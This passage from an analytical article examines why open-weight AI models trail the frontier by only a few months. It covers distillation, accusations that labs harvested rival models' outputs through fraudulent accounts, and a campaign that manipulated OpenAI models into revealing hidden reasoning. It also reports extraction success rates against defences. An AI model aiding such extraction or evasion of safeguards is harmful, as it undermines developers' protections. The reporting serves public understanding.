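| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA's science questions it scores only a little above the 25% it would get by guessing. A developer who judged distillation by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how well it works.

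Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can save "several-fold" in computing power across a broad range of skills. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's saving. If the guess is right, distillation could account for most of the factor of four to six in the calculation above.

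### The accusations

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy Claude's abilities, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

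MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of the exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that, at 10,000 tokens each, these would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert has said this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

But the companies that took the most data did not come closest to the frontier. Moonshot and Z.ai have led the open-weight field for most of 2026, while MiniMax has not, and Anthropic did not name Z.ai in February. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the companies may also have used other teachers.

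OpenAI made a similar accusation in September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning the company hides from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so data from this campaign can have contributed little to that model, though it could have contributed more to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October.

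Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) goes further and says that overseas laboratories have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American ones. It also accuses Zhipu of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models. Anthropic and OpenAI know more than anyone else about the traffic on their own services, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. OpenAI used its latest report to call for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

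### Two experiments on hidden reasoning

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that the subject lacked good quantitative analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published experiments that provide some.

Anthropic trained student models on the work of Claude Opus 4.8. The student that learned from Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and the one that learned from summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). OpenAI ran a similar comparison on security tasks, giving the same starting model either exact reasoning or summaries with final answers. Students with the exact reasoning did better after the initial training and some reinforcement learning (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

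Both experiments compare one kind of distillation with another. They show that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, by about nine points in Anthropic's test. To measure how much distillation shortens the lag, a researcher would also need a student model that had learned nothing from a rival's model, or had learned from a freely available one, and would then have to convert the difference in scores into months. As of early December, estimates of this effect are still informed guesses.

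The companies' new defences may soon provide a better test of whether unauthorised distillation is the main reason open-weight models stay close to the frontier. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's internal attackers extracted hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If distillation is the main reason, the lag should grow as developers run out of old data.

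The lag has not grown yet. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, and Fable 5.1 had extra protection against attempts to extract its reasoning. In 52 days, Moonshot could hardly have collected enough data from Fable 5.1, trained a new model from scratch and tested it. It may instead have continued training Kimi K3, which is the same size, or used data from older models. Either way, Moonshot probably did not achieve its shortest lag by copying Fable 5.1.

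Defences against distillation also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers. O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning from honest customers, who need it because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

### Lambert's case for the laboratories' own work

Lambert accepts that Chinese developers distil American models but thinks this matters less and less. Recorded reasoning is excellent material for the start of post-training, but models now gain most of their strength from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model being trained has to make its own attempts. A large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Some commentators suggest that Chinese developers pay to have a leading American model grade them. At a dollar per attempt, grading alone would cost $20 million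 to $40 million, and Lambert adds that those models are slow and might be no better than a purpose-built grader.

He also says researchers do not know how to get the most out of a strong teacher. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, now an old model, and attempts to build a better one with stronger teachers have failed. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this, because it kept the same teacher and varied how much of the reasoning the student saw.

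Lambert gives several other reasons for the short lag. The Chinese laboratories are following an approach that others have shown to work, and an engineer at Moonshot told him that this makes development cheaper. Brand describes teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who work on a single model and ignore side projects. Both think the laboratories have much more computing power than they did a year earlier, thanks to chips in other countries, smuggled chips and a growing supply of Chinese chips. The Chinese developer LongCat says it trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

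Access to training data may explain part of the delay. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview with Lambert, Shao says a researcher in Beijing told her that American laboratories pay tens of millions of dollars for specialised training data and get exclusive use of it for a while. According to the researcher, Chinese laboratories wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's account, but the wait it describes would produce a lag of months even without distillation.

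Much of this evidence comes from the companies. Lambert visited several in April, usually with communications staff in the room, and Brand advises caution about what they said. Lambert also worries that a crackdown on distillation would hurt academics and small companies, who rely on it. Still, his argument about reinforcement learning is technical, and Epoch AI cites it as a limit on how much distillation can explain.

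The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lambert thinks a laboratory can use samples from a leading model to "gain a few months on a specific domain". Since the whole lag is only a few months, that could be half of it or more in the fields where it happens. Epoch AI does not think distillation makes up the whole shortage. Most likely, copied methods and well-run laboratories provide the general ability, and distillation gives a faster start in particular skills. This explanation also fits SemiAnalysis's cycles, in which open-weight developers catch up after a proprietary company finds something new.

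### The American recovery

American developers can also copy and distill models, so these methods do not explain why American open-weight models fell behind Chinese ones. Most of the American companies with the most computing power did not try to compete. As Lambert told Shao, Anthropic and OpenAI earn more by keeping their weights private. Chinese companies find it hard to win contracts with American businesses, so they lose little American revenue by publishing their weights, and doing so gets American developers to use their models.

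Meta was the main exception until its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, which Lambert blames on executives fighting for influence. Meta then moved its best work to closed models. The smaller American developers that remained found that catching up takes experience as well as money.

The recovery began in October 2026. Reflection, an American start-up, announced its first model, Beam, and Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open soon afterwards. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that without these two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been "reduced roughly by half".

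The estimate is a judgement, and it soon went out of date because Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro six days later. At the end of October no downloadable model scored above 32 on the Intelligence Index, so Muse Spark Open was at least 14 points behind Kimi's 46. In December Amazon's Ergo scored about 38, which nearly halved the gap again, to about eight points. Ergo was still 175 days behind the proprietary frontier when it came out.

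Amazon's Ergo was a surprise because the company had closed its laboratory for advanced AI in July. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, suggests a commercial motive. NVIDIA and Amazon both make chips, and good free models give customers a reason to rent or buy those chips. Amazon's chief executive has also said that customers want a model they can control and worry about depending on Chinese ones. In July, Lambert had guessed that an American company, most likely NVIDIA, Thinking Machines or Reflection, would join the leading open-weight developers by late November. Amazon joined them instead, close to that date.

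### Decisions about publishing weights

The lag can change by months without anyone building a better or worse model. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro private, Ergo would probably have been the best open-weight model on 3 December, and Raschka would have measured 177 days instead of 93.

Each day that a developer waits to publish finished weights adds a day to the lag at release. In September, Mozilla had a separate category for models whose weights were "promised, not shipped". Later lags shrink by a day for each day that a proprietary company holds back a record-setting model, unless a rival reaches the same score in the meantime.

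Safety work can affect both an open model's release date and its score. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training against misuse, because people who download it can run it without the safeguards on Meta's own service. By the time the open model came out, Meta had already released a newer closed version, Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks the open model is a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2 and that the safety training lowered its Intelligence Index score by about one point. Even a drop that small can change a model's lag by weeks or months.

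Companies also change their minds about publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open models were the way forward. Meta then turned towards closed models, and now it publishes some weights again. Days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. In July it said its next large model would be open. Baidu went from closed to open after the success of DeepSeek-R1. The measured lag therefore depends partly on the business plans of a few companies.

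Several recent American releases come with licences designed to earn money for the publishers. Companies with more than $20 million a month in revenue need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in their products, and Amazon has a revenue-sharing licence for Ergo. Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows whether these arrangements earn enough to last. If they don't, the American recovery could be brief.

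### What could change the lag in 2027

Computing power is the strongest reason to expect a longer lag. If the frontier grows tenfold a year, as in the calculation above, each doubling of the difference in computing power adds 3.6 months to the lag. American companies are building data centres at a record rate, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it might be widening.

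Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting chips in other countries. A new American rule on remote access is meant to stop this, and the newsletter ChinaTalk predicted in November that the rule would slow China's AI. More chips from Huawei and other domestic makers would have the opposite effect.

Better defences against distillation could also lengthen the lag. If they cut E from 4.6 to 2, the same formula gives a lag of more than eight months instead of four. We would expect an effect of this size if Epoch AI's guess about distillation is right. If the defences work but the lag stays at three or four months through 2027, that would support Lambert's view. The leading companies may also pull ahead by using their best models for research before anyone else can.

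Predictions of a growing lag have a poor record so far. Lambert expected the lag to grow because each new generation of models costs much more to train and serve, but said in July that the opposite seemed to be happening. More American companies now publish strong models, Chinese laboratories are starting to buy more training data, and President Xi Jinping committed China to open AI in a speech that month. Competition among more developers should shorten the wait between good open-weight releases, which would lower the average current lag.

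Restrictions on using models would limit buyers' choices but would not necessarily change Raschka's figures. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the summer and decided against it. Under such a ban, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be 93 days behind, but American companies would have to use Ergo instead.

If the leading companies kept their strongest models for internal use, open-weight developers could no longer distil those models or learn from products what is possible. The developers would probably fall further behind the leading companies, even as Raschka's count showed them catching up.
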